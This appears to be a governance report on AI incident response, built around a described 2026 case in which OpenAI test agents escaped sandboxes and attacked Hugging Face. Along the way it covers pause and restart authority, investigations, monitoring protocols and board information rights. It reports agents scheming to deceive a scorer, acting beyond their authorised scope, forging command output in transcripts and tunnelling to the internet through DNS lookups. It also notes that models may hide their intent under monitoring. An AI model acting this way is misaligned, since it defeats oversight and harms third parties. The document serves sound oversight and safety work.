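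Within hours the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, which gave them the correct answer to any task. But they had read the paper describing the test, and expected an automated scorer to inspect their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up this inspection, so the stolen flags would have earned full marks. Instead of simply submitting them, the agents spent days on schemes to deceive the scorer, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of a search for clues about how the scorer worked.

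The researchers examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. AI tools labelled the reasons that appeared in the agents' written reasoning, and an agent could have several:

- 97 were interested in the scorer
- 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts
- 21 wanted to help other agents

The scorer was the main reason for about 60 of them, and solutions or records were the main reason for about 30, though the researchers had no time to check the labels carefully. A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to what causes its behaviour.

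Even so, the finding matters for prevention. The earlier explanation, which The Decoder repeated in July, was that the agents had broken in to steal the test's answers. A company that believed this might guard its answer keys more closely, which would do little to stop agents that already had the answers.

The investigation's findings also make it hard to attribute the incident to a faulty test alone. The agents looked for a way to cheat because their tasks were impossible, but many attacked Hugging Face even after writing that doing so was outside their task. One agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. A search of the transcripts found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

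The researchers found no evidence that a person had directed the attack. The original instructions limited agents to the specified weakness, but once on the message board, agents took assignments from one another. An OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained them to collaborate in certain cases. That training might partly explain why they joined, but the agreement did not cover investigating it.

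### When AI tools read the evidence

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read. Many ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. The researchers gave most of the work to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. These tools produced well over a thousand pages of analysis but made mistakes, in one case omitting a large amount of data from a draft chart.

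More worryingly, the tools tended to accept the attacking agents' point of view. One attacker had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The first AI reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. In a New York Times article carried by The Indian Express, Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous". Wijk and colleagues did not catch the tools deliberately misleading them, but could not rule it out.

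The attackers had also tampered with the evidence. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents had made a command appear to return output it had not produced. The examples the researchers noticed were all small, obvious trials, but subtler ones would have been harder to detect.

Investigators could not have done a comparable investigation in six days without AI tools, so directors shouldn't reject evidence just because a model helped to analyse it. They should ask which conclusions a person has checked against the original records. Having another developer's model reread a sample of the records would also help, as it may not make the same mistakes.

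### The dispute over who set the limits

OpenAI dictated the terms, limited the scope and allowed the researchers into its offices for only a few days, according to the same Times article in The Indian Express. One critic it quoted, Buck Shlegeris, is chief executive of Redwood, which took part in the investigation. He said the investigation had covered a small part of events and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after July 13, probably mattered more for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing it.

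Protecting intellectual property was one reason for the redactions. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that assessors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though the makers of those systems also want to protect their intellectual property.

OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers in and supported publication of their report. It called the collaboration an important precedent and said it would use the experience to improve its support for future investigations. Wijk and colleagues also called it an excellent precedent and praised staff for answering questions and supplying more data. But they acknowledged that their work depends on good relations with companies. They had worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and said this worry had affected their judgement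 calls during drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions.

The published evidence gives little reason to think OpenAI steered the findings about the agents. The company twice extended the visit, and the data it added made the account more alarming. The criticism of the scope is much stronger, because the researchers had agreed not to assess the safeguards and OpenAI's directors therefore could not use the report to decide whether they now worked. OpenAI's safety committee was overseeing the company's review, so it was the natural body to choose the questions and should have insisted that the researchers assess the safeguards.

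### Embedded evaluators and compulsory audits

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company for a long period, with continuing access to its systems and staff. This would reduce the time outsiders spend learning how everything works. Cotra said her team didn't understand the complex way the agents had organised themselves until its last day at OpenAI. An evaluator who had been there since spring would already have known the package store and the monitoring tools, and might have heard about the May message board at the time.

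Permanent evaluators may come to depend on the company. They need its permission to stay, and working beside its staff every day may lead them to see problems as the staff do. Three researchers on a brief visit felt pressure to preserve a good relationship with the company, and a permanent team would feel more. A board can reduce this risk by giving its safety committee the power to appoint and remove the evaluators, and by letting them report to the committee without management's approval.

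Money creates a similar conflict, which is at issue in the dispute over the consulting firm Accenture's commercial ties to Anthropic. A firm that earns fees by helping customers adopt a developer's models could lose business if it reported that those models were unsafe. Separating its assessors from its sales staff would help, but the firm would still have the conflict. Directors should at least know how much an assessor earns from the developer, including through joint work for other clients. METR's free credits are a smaller concern because METR used them for the investigation itself.

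Illinois will require audits by law from 2028, so developers there will not be able to avoid scrutiny by choosing not to invite auditors. The requirement alone does not make an auditor independent, because independence also depends on who selects and pays the auditor and who decides what the audit covers. An audit on a fixed timetable may begin months after an incident, when staff have rebuilt the systems and erased some of the evidence.

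A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* proposed an approach closer to how the United States handles plane crashes, which the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency, investigates without waiting for an airline's invitation. The commenter wanted AI developers to give a neutral investigator the same level of access and full editorial control, and suggested that the law should require this for incidents above a set level of severity. The company would then have no say over which week the investigators could study.

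## Who decides to stop, restart or change a system

An independent investigation takes weeks, and by the time it ends a company has made most of the decisions that limit the damage. On July 19, 2026, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert at 12:03 GMT, and at 17:37 responders began stopping the hacking evaluation that had triggered it. During those five and a half hours, according to the timeline OpenAI published, agents read the company's stored secrets, took full control of a server and gave themselves an administrator account. No board could have met in time to prevent this, but a board can decide in advance who may stop a system and who may restart it.

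### Minutes, days and weeks

In the first minutes after an alert, a responder decides whether to stop a workload, meaning a particular training run, test or task. Nobody knows the cause yet, so the responder has little information beyond the alert.

Over the next few days, executives decide how far the stop should extend, because the consequences are now too large for an engineer to be responsible for. They choose which models to isolate, look for other tests with the same weakness and set the conditions for resuming work.

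Over the following weeks, the board or its safety committee decides whether the company may restart its riskiest work or release the model. It also considers lasting changes, such as retraining the model or dropping a type of test.

Problems arise when a decision falls to people who work on the wrong timescale for it. A committee is too slow to stop a run at three in the morning. An engineer who lets a dangerous test resume is deciding how much risk the company should take, which more senior people should decide. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7, two days after finding that agents had taken over its package store. Not For Private Gain attributes decisions of this kind, including how quickly to resume, to OpenAI employees but does not identify them.

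### Incident command and authority given in advance

California's fire services developed incident command after wildfires in 1970 killed 16 people. Crews from different agencies had arrived with different ranks and radio codes, and it was often unclear who was in charge. Under the new system, one commander directs the response, while other people run operations, planning, supplies and finance. Each supervisor manages roughly three to seven people. A commander who leaves explicitly hands over to a successor, so that exactly one person is in charge at all times.

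The system also has a safety officer, who watches for danger and can immediately halt an unsafe action without asking the commander. AI developers could copy this role. A commander tracing an intrusion is busy working out what has already happened, so someone else should check whether the AI system is still doing harm and have the power to stop it.

Companies need to delegate the power to stop a system in advance, partly because fear of blame discourages engineers from acting. An engineer who halts a colleague's expensive run over a false alarm will be criticised, and since most alarms are false, letting the run continue usually turns out to be right. In the United States, the operators of a nuclear reactor can shut it down without consulting the plant's owner, which removes some of the pressure to keep it running.

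A useful delegation names the roles that can stop, restart or change a system, the systems covered and the events that trigger this power. It also protects anyone who stops a system in good faith. The board should approve the delegation and then ask how often staff use it. If a company runs thousands of agents and nobody has stopped one in a year, the directors should ask why.

AI developers may have few people with experience in safety-critical industries. David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, resigned in October 2026. In a passage quoted on Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, he wrote that in three and a half years he had never, as far as he knew, met a colleague who had worked on aircraft or reactor safety. He wants developers to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough redundancy that one person's mistake does not cause a disaster.

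### Why restarting should need higher approval

Stopping a test by mistake usually wastes some computing time and delays the work, while restarting it by mistake can repeat the incident, with agents that may have learned from their first attempt. The company has more time and better evidence when deciding whether to restart than when deciding whether to stop. It is also under more pressure, because every day of the pause costs money and the people who report that the project is fixed are often the ones who want it back.

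Aviation regulators treat stopping and restarting differently. After the second 737 MAX crash, they grounded the aircraft within days, before anyone had established the full cause. The US Federal Aviation Administration took about 20 months to let it fly again. The agency required new software and pilot training, and each stored aircraft had to complete a test flight before carrying passengers.

Responders may hesitate to stop a system if restarting it takes a board vote, so a company can match the approval required to the reason for the stop. The incident commander could restart a run that turned out to have a broken script. An executive outside the project could approve a restart after agents crossed an internal boundary. If agents had reached the internet or someone else's computers, the safety committee would decide whether to restart.

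Stopping a system can cause harm. Customers may depend on a released model, and ending a process can destroy evidence held in its memory. Whoever orders a stop should therefore specify what to preserve. OpenAI kept the storage of its compromised package store on July 5, but the rebuild still erased the agents' message board.

### OpenAI's response protocol

OpenAI redesigned its response after the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and the company's technical report describe a process with these steps:

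1. Automated detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions.
2. The system aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing.
3. The response depends on severity. A likely violation of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour, and they can end the experiment.
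4. If those teams cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
5. If nobody answers the page, software will end the evaluation. OpenAI was still building this part in August.

The fourth step reverses the burden of proof, so staff need a reason to continue. On June 27, on-call staff were looking for a reason to stop the hacking evaluation when they advised that it could continue. Under the new rule, expecting hostile traffic from a hacking test would not have been a conclusive reason to let it run.

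The two 30-minute periods can add up to an hour, which is enough time for agents to do a lot. On July 11, the agents posted credentials on their message board 26 minutes after obtaining them from a Hugging Face server. So the rule works best when monitors catch an early step. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but this comes from the company's own retrospective test on an incident its engineers had already studied closely.

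Monitoring a model's written reasoning can also lead the model to hide its intent, according to earlier OpenAI research reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

For decisions that take longer than an hour, OpenAI plans to clarify who has the right to pause or end an activity, isolate systems, contain an incident, coordinate notices to affected parties and approve restoration. It also plans to set thresholds for misbehaviour during training, with three possible responses: immediate containment, a correction while training continues, or a correction before the next run.

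The published plan lists these decisions without assigning them to anyone. It describes the safety committee as providing independent oversight, but does not specify which severity level requires telling the committee, or whether "approving restoration" is ever the committee's decision. Nor does it specify who makes the final decision if the head of research wants to restart and the head of safety objects. The committee could fill this gap by requiring its own vote before any restart after an outside intrusion.

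### When the automatic stop failed

The new process faced a serious test on September 20. An agent in training had to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found that the system for looking up internet addresses was still connected to the outside internet. It used those lookups to send questions to a public chatbot, first asking for the capital of France to check that the route worked. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the agent then sent 18 more questions, including four that asked for ways to reach the wider web.

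Detection worked well. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the alert came within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the training run did not shut down automatically as it should have, and Business Standard quotes OpenAI as saying that this caused confusion over whether it should have stopped at all. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement, five times the 30 minutes that the rule allows for a serious alert.

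An automatic stop can make people slower to act, because they assume that the system has either dealt with the problem or classified it as harmless. The person who acknowledges an alert should have to confirm that the run has ended, and end it if it hasn't. In this case the delay of two and a half hours seems to have done little damage, since the agent was asking a chatbot for help with a puzzle, but the same delay on July 11 would have done much more.

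### Five responses a committee can recommend

Once the immediate danger has passed, a safety committee can recommend one or more of five responses. Each needs different evidence, and the committee should write down the conditions for lifting it before pressure to restart the system builds.

| Response | Evidence that supports it | Condition for lifting it |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with monitoring | Staff understand the cause, and monitors reliably catch the behaviour in tests | A set period passes without a repeat |
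| Restrict | The behaviour depends on a tool or permission that the company can remove | The model behaves well in a sealed test with the permission restored |
| Pause | Nobody can rule out a serious cause, or agents crossed a boundary by an unknown route | Staff have closed the route, and a determined search has found no other |
| Retrain | The behaviour recurs in sound tests, or training rewarded it | The new version passes tests that the old one failed, plus some it has never met |
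| Withdraw | The model remains unsafe, and no safeguard makes up for it | None for that model, and its successor needs fresh evidence |

Restricting a system, rather than stopping it, is often enough. In early experiments, OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software it uses for customers could cut a model's tendency to attack forbidden systems to under 1% of its former level. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a smaller case in July that combined a pause with restrictions. The company suspended staff access to a long-running model after failures that its existing tests had missed. Before restoring access, it built new tests from those failures, added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions, and gave users more control.

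Restricting a system sometimes fails because the model keeps behaviour it learned in training. OpenAI rebuilt the package store in early July, but on July 8 agents created a new message board. Those agents came from a model trained while the old board was running. During that training, OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded agents for probing their surroundings, and they did so more often as training went on. Rebuilding the store did not change this behaviour, so a committee that asks only about infrastructure will miss the problem.

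### OpenAI's pauses and restarts

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then examined the remaining workloads one by one. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer.

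Smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI had a further reason for caution in early August, when its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical hacking ability in its next model, Astra. The company then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools.

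OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the restart to new safety and security requirements for the training environment, and says that some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. It does not say who judged that the requirements had been met. Not For Private Gain objects that the Preparedness Framework was supposed to set out safeguards for critical models before one existed, and that OpenAI was instead improvising them. Ten days before the restart, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting its safety rules. The objection is strong because a company that writes its restart conditions during the pause can adjust them to whatever it has managed to fix.

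The requirements included keeping risky workloads off the internet, but the September 20 incident happened 23 days after the restart. OpenAI had relied on a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to run, and admitted that the argument rested on a false assumption about internet access. It permanently ended that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

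This time OpenAI published conditions in advance. It would resume after confirming that the gap was closed and doing more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It also abandoned the model involved, although training had correctly penalised the behaviour, and planned a new training run with more work on alignment.

Training and internal use resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, and the public learned of this on October 23. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of the red-teaming, in which teams of AI agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws. If it had closed only the gap from September 20, as it had closed only the known route on July 6, all of them would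 have remained when training resumed.

OpenAI also dropped plans to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model. In tests that tempted models to attack nearby systems, the original Astra never tried, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of cases. Good results for one version may not hold for the next, so a committee should ask for new tests of each version.

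OpenAI credits its incident responders with the smallest of these decisions, stopping the evaluations on July 19. For the larger ones, its announcements use "we", which doesn't identify who decided. The safety committee has the power to halt a release, but there is no public evidence that it ordered any of these pauses, approved either restart or shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It may have made all of these decisions, or learned of them afterwards.

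### Anthropic's narrower stops

Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations in July. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, as it disclosed on August 31 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It did not stop training its most capable models altogether. The Next Web reports that in mid-August Anthropic had cited a 186-page risk report to argue that a pause on those models was unnecessary while its safeguards held.

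These positions are consistent if the danger came from particular environments, and Anthropic had some evidence that it did, because one partner had built all the faulty tests. But one of Anthropic's models had kept attacking after recognising that its targets were real, and closing a test environment does not correct that behaviour. As with OpenAI, the public record does not show who made these decisions.

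### The argument over pausing

A pause makes sense when the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost. Let p be the chance of serious harm if work continues, q the chance if work resumes after the pause, H the size of the harm and C the cost of pausing. The company should pause if

(p − q) × H > C.

Most of the value of a pause comes from what staff do during it. In an invented example, a pause costs $200 million and the chance of harm is 2%. If the pause removes the risk completely, it is worthwhile if the harm would exceed $10 billion. If the company fixes little and the chance falls only to 1.5%, the harm would have to exceed $40 billion.

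Directors will seldom know the probability of harm, p, to within a factor of ten. This favours a short pause, because a few days of investigation can change the estimate a great deal, and the company can restart the system later but can't undo an intrusion. Outsiders also bear much of the harm, so a company that counts only its own losses will pause too rarely.

Cost is the most obvious objection. OpenAI says its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone uses about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. That expense continues after the restart, and over a year it could well exceed the cost of a two-week pause. Directors who assume the pause is the main expense may approve it and then let managers cut the monitoring.

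Competition is a more serious objection. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped the pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The reasoning is that if careful companies stop, careless ones will set the pace of development and the world will be no safer.

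This argument is some reason not to stop development for a year, but a weak reason not to stop a run for a week because agents have escaped. Those agents are just as dangerous to the people whose computers they can reach, however reckless a rival is, and a week seldom decides who leads the industry. The exception also lets each developer judge its own position, and every developer can claim to lack a significant lead, so if all of them adopted Anthropic's rule, perhaps none would ever pause.

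Companies could agree to slow development together, but this carries legal risk. TechSpot links an antitrust lawsuit to Sam Altman's support for Dario Amodei's call to slow development. Competition law mainly deals with agreements between rivals, so a board that pauses its own company's work after an incident takes much less legal risk.

A pause can also hold up safety research, since researchers have to run a model to find out why it cheats. OpenAI dealt with this by moving safety and alignment work to its new, more secure environments first. This is better than exempting safety research from the pause, because the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face intrusion was itself safety work, intended to show which safeguards the model would need.

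Some critics think pauses of this length are far too short. Robinson argues that before building much more capable systems, developers need new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching. If he is right, repairing the sandbox would not be enough to meet the restart conditions. A board that agreed with him would have to stop developing more capable models indefinitely, which no board has done.

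### The split vote in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes a company called OpenBrain whose researchers find signs that their best model, Agent-4, is working against them. The evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival is only about two months behind. An oversight committee of company leaders and government officials votes on whether to keep using the model, and the rest of the story depends on its decision.

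The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 after some quick fixes, and the story ends in human extinction. In the other, it votes 8–2 to slow the model's use and investigate, and the investigation shows that Agent-4 has been deceiving the company. Both outcomes are fictional, so the votes are not evidence of how a real committee would behave. Readers also know that Agent-4 is deceiving the company, but the committee does not know this when it votes.

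The 6–4 vote is still useful for testing voting rules. If the company had been required to stop a suspect model first and get seven of the ten votes to restart it, the same 6–4 vote would have kept Agent-4 switched off. If two of the six members in favour had been executives who had to abstain because their bonuses depended on the model, the vote would have been tied at 4–4. A tie leaves things as they are, so if the model was running when the committee met, it would have kept running.

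A seven-vote rule could let four stubborn or badly informed members keep a harmless system switched off for months. To reduce that risk, the committee could require seven votes for a restart in the first 30 days and a simple majority after that, provided that an outside evaluator had reported by then. This would give the minority time to get its questions answered without giving it a permanent veto.

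### How a board can check that repairs work

After OpenAI rebuilt its package store on July 6, the server rejected three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it. Agents were back on the internet within two days. OpenAI has not said that it relied on those three failures, but they would have been very weak evidence that the rebuild had worked. Even if each attempt had a 63% chance of success, all three would fail about 5% of the time.

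If 300 attempts all failed, that would suggest a success rate below about 1%. At a 1% rate, a company running 1,000 agents could still expect about ten escapes if each agent tried once. The estimate also assumes that attempts are independent, whereas the agents in July shared what they learned. Directors should ask how many attempts the testers made, how much computing power they used, and whether they let the attacking agents cooperate.

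The tests should cover more than the original flaw. Staff can put the same model back into the situation that led to the incident and observe what it does. They can also trigger a false alarm without warning and time how long the run takes to stop. Such a drill might have exposed the faulty shutdown before September 20. Each repair needs a named owner and a retest date, because later changes to the system can undo it.

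OpenAI's testing before the October 1 restart went much further than its checks in July. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments and a large red-teaming effort with its strongest models. According to the company's statement in The Tribune, the testing found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors detecting it. A director should ask about difficult ways too, since the agents in July spent days on difficult routes. The claim also depends on how well the monitors work.

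Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported on October 22 that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By the time of the report, training had been running again for three weeks. The safety committee could have delayed the restart until the two organisations had retested the flaws.

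## Clearance and need-to-know rules for incident information

A safety committee can insist on retesting a flaw only if it knows the flaw exists. But each extra person who knows how an unrepaired flaw works makes a leak more likely. Companies handle this tension with need-to-know, the rule that people receive only the restricted information their task requires. The rule works badly if managers treat every detail of an incident as equally secret, or if they decide that directors have no need to know.

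### Four reasons to restrict information

An account of how an agent left its sandbox may help an attacker exploit the same flaws. Until those flaws are fixed, only the people working on the fix, including the software's maker, need the details. OpenAI told JFrog privately about the flaws its agents had found in the package store, worked with the company to reproduce them and check the patches, and later described the attacks in public. The restriction should end once users of the software have had time to install the patch.

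The next intruder at an AI developer may be another AI system. On July 19, agents based on a different OpenAI research model found a signing key, and code for using it, which earlier agents had left in a part of the package store that anyone could read. They used the key and code to make themselves administrators again. A company therefore has to keep sensitive incident reports out of any file store or chat channel that its agents can search.

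Some incident information exposes trade secrets or personal data. A company can choose to reveal its own trade secrets, for example to an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement, and they may stay sensitive for years. Personal data, however, belongs to people who had no part in the incident. Only investigators who need it should see it, and the company should delete its copies when the investigation and any legal duty to keep them have ended. Removing a name is often enough. OpenAI's technical report calls one affected company "Organization 1" but still explains how agents used an account there to store stolen credentials.

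The company's lawyers, its directors and the few employees who need the legal advice can read legally privileged incident information. The privilege does not expire, but the company can waive it.

When a government classifies information about an incident, officials decide who may read it and when the restriction ends. OpenAI has a contract with the Pentagon, and *Not For Private Gain* has asked whether the company's safety committee reviewed it. If a model misbehaved inside a classified system, directors without clearance might be unable to read the incident report, whatever powers they held over the company.

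One report can contain all four kinds of information. It is better to split it than to restrict the whole document to the smallest group, so that one paragraph of attack code doesn't keep the rest from the board. Each restriction should include its reason, the name of whoever imposed it and a review date. Embarrassment is not a valid reason, but a manager who wants to hide an embarrassing decision can usually cite a trade secret on the same page instead.

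Need-to-know rules also make it harder to connect events. One OpenAI team saw the agents' message board in May and another saw it in June, and neither could have judged what the other needed to know. There is no evidence that secrecy kept the teams from connecting what they saw, but strict need-to-know rules could have done so. At least one person outside the incident response should be able to read every restricted incident file.

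### The Traffic Light Protocol

Incident responders at different organisations often have to share sensitive details quickly, without negotiating a contract first. Many of them use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of response teams. Version 2.0, which came out in August 2022 and which *Traffic Light Protocol* summarises, has these levels:

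- **TLP:RED** is for named recipients only, such as the people in a meeting.
- **TLP:AMBER+STRICT** allows recipients to share the information inside their own organisation with people who need to know it.
- **TLP:AMBER** also allows them to share it with their organisation's clients, again only if the clients need to know.
- **TLP:GREEN** allows sharing with peers and partner organisations in the same community, but not through public channels.
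- **TLP:CLEAR** allows sharing with anyone.

The source of the information chooses the label. Under the earlier version of FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, a recipient who wants to share the information more widely than the label allows must first get the source's explicit permission.

Staff who receive a note marked TLP:AMBER may pass it to customers who need it, so an AI developer should normally mark a note about an unpatched flaw TLP:AMBER+STRICT or TLP:RED. The labels do not show why the information is sensitive or when it will stop being so, and the company needs to add the reason and a review date itself.

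### What a director is entitled to see

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets directors examine the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to their position. Finding out whether AI agents have escaped a sandbox is such a purpose. If managers refuse, the director can go to the Court of Chancery, where the company has to show that the purpose is improper. The court has called this right "essentially unfettered", and the right normally covers legal advice the company received during the director's term. Managers can decide what directors receive by default, but an internal need-to-know rule does not remove a director's right to ask for more.

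The right has limits. A director who wanted the records in order to help a competitor would have an improper purpose. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the court described three situations in which a company may withhold privileged material from a director:

- The director agreed to the limit beforehand.
- The board openly formed a special committee without the director, and the committee has its own lawyers.
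- The director and the company have become adversaries, so that the director can no longer reasonably expect to be a client of the board's lawyers.

Directors must also keep what they learn confidential. *The Corporate Governance of National Security* (Verstein, 2018) explains that a director generally can't pass company information to the shareholder who nominated him, or hide from the board relevant information that the shareholder gives him. Directors normally have equal access to information because they stop speaking freely when they suspect one another of leaking or concealing it.

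A director's statutory right covers only the corporation on whose board they sit. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the operating company's, so he cannot use this right to demand the operating company's records. His access probably depends on the contract that gives the committee its rights, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose the contract's wording. Kolter may therefore have a weaker legal claim to incident records than colleagues who sit on both boards. A clause giving every committee member the same access as an operating-company director would fix this.

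### Directors without clearance at defence contractors

US defence contractors have long had boards on which some directors are not allowed to see important information. Their rules are only a comparison here, since there is no public evidence that any AI developer applies them to AI incidents.

A clearance is a formal finding that a person may be given a class of restricted information. Under the need-to-know rule, someone with a clearance still needs a reason to see a particular document. *§ 117.7 Procedures*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), requires the senior manager, the security officer and the head of the insider-threat programme at each contractor to hold a clearance. The senior manager must also stay fully informed about the classified work and cannot delegate accountability for the facility.

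The contractor lists anyone else with real influence, including directors and majority owners. The government then either requires them to obtain a clearance or lets the company exclude them. To exclude a director, the board passes a resolution that names the person and affirms that he or she "will not require, will not have, and can be effectively and formally excluded from" classified information. A narrower resolution excludes someone only from the higher classification levels. Nuclear licensees follow a similar procedure under the NRC's *§ 95.18 Key personnel*.

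The resolution must also affirm that the excluded person's position does not allow them to harm the company's classified work. This condition would be the hardest for an AI developer to meet, because a director who received no incident reports could still vote to release the model. A board that withholds information from someone should also exclude that person from the related decisions.

Contractors under foreign ownership or influence often also need a permanent board committee called the government security committee. According to the eCFR, its members are outside directors or their equivalents, and company officers who sit on the board and hold clearances. The committee makes sure the company investigates security violations promptly and reports them. The security officer is its principal adviser and attends its meetings. Management needs the chair's agreement to appoint or replace that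 officer.

Verstein found that nearly 400 companies had such arrangements, and that 317 of these companies had at least one "inside" director representing a foreign investor. Inside directors may not see classified information, even if they need it to understand the company's business risks. The investor can't avoid this restriction by choosing someone who already has a clearance, because inside directors must not hold one.

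These boards protect secrets but are somewhat less competent as a result. Companies tend to pick retired officers whom the government will readily approve, and then find them very hard to remove. People in the industry told Verstein that some kept their seats despite performing poorly, including a former senior officer who could not use a laptop. Few directors understand AI well, and a developer that also required them to have a clearance would have even fewer to choose from.

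The security officer's position is the part most worth copying. It is a working precedent for giving the chair of a safety committee a say in who becomes head of safety or chief information security officer, and an AI developer could adopt this arrangement without using clearances.

### Legal privilege and the Capital One ruling

Lawyers often lead incident investigations because some of what they produce is privileged, meaning that the company can withhold it from opponents in court. In the United States, attorney–client privilege covers confidential communications made to seek or give legal advice. Work-product protection covers material that lawyers or their experts prepare because they expect litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts, so opponents can still ask an engineer when an alert arrived, even if the engineer has already told a lawyer.

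After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI used outside lawyers and experts "retained to assist counsel", including the security company CrowdStrike. Companies usually seek legal privilege for technical work this way. This limits who can read the work, because a company can lose the privilege by sharing a document with outsiders, or with employees who don't need the legal advice. Directors can normally read privileged documents without risking the privilege, since they act for the company, which is the client. An evaluator such as METR is an outsider, so it is safer to give evaluators the original logs than a lawyer's memo about them.

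Putting a lawyer in charge of an investigation does not guarantee that its report will stay confidential. In 2019 a hacker obtained the personal data of about 106 million people from Capital One, a US bank. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant, a security firm, to help with such incidents. After the breach, the bank's lawyers signed a new agreement for Mandiant to provide the same services under their direction. Customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report.

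In May 2020 a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report, and a district judge upheld the order in June. Work-product protection did not apply because the bank had not shown that the report would have looked substantially different without the prospect of a lawsuit. The bank had initially paid Mandiant from a retainer classed as a business expense, and had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. The ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, and an investigation that really is about litigation could still be protected.

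The ruling gives lawyers a reason to keep reports from the people who could learn from them. A company can reduce this conflict by running two investigations, as the retailer Target did after its 2013 data breach. One established the facts for business purposes, and the other helped lawyers prepare for litigation. A federal court let Target withhold most of the disputed material from the second. If an AI developer did the same, plaintiffs might obtain the factual report. The developer should accept that risk, because engineers can't repair a system using a report they aren't allowed to read, and the safety committee needs an account of the facts that it can share.

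### Who should receive what during a live incident

In this illustrative case, agents have escaped through a flaw in widely used software. Responders have stopped the run, but the software's maker needs a week to write a patch. The table shows what the company should send each group without waiting for a request.

| Reader | What they receive | What the company holds back | When |
|---|---|---|---|
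| Responders | Everything they need to find and close the flaw, including the attack code | Legal advice and unrelated personal data | Immediately |
| Chief executive | What happened, who is at risk, and the options with their costs | Attack code | Within an hour |
| Safety committee | The same facts, earlier related events and any disagreement among staff, with a private briefing on the flaw if members ask | Attack code | A call to the chair the same day and a written report within 24 hours |
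| Full board | A summary of the harm, the legal exposure and the decisions ahead | The name of the flawed software until a patch is out | Within two days, or sooner if the board must decide something |
| Outside evaluator | Original logs and transcripts, including the attack if it bears on the evaluator's questions | Legal advice and unrelated personal data | Within days, and before anyone erases evidence |
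| General staff | Which systems to avoid, what to preserve and whom to contact | The method of attack and the names of victims | As soon as they need to act, with a fuller account after the patch |

The software's maker should have the fullest access to incident information, along with the responders. The notice to general staff should contain nothing that would cause harm if it leaked, because a notice with thousands of readers probably will leak.

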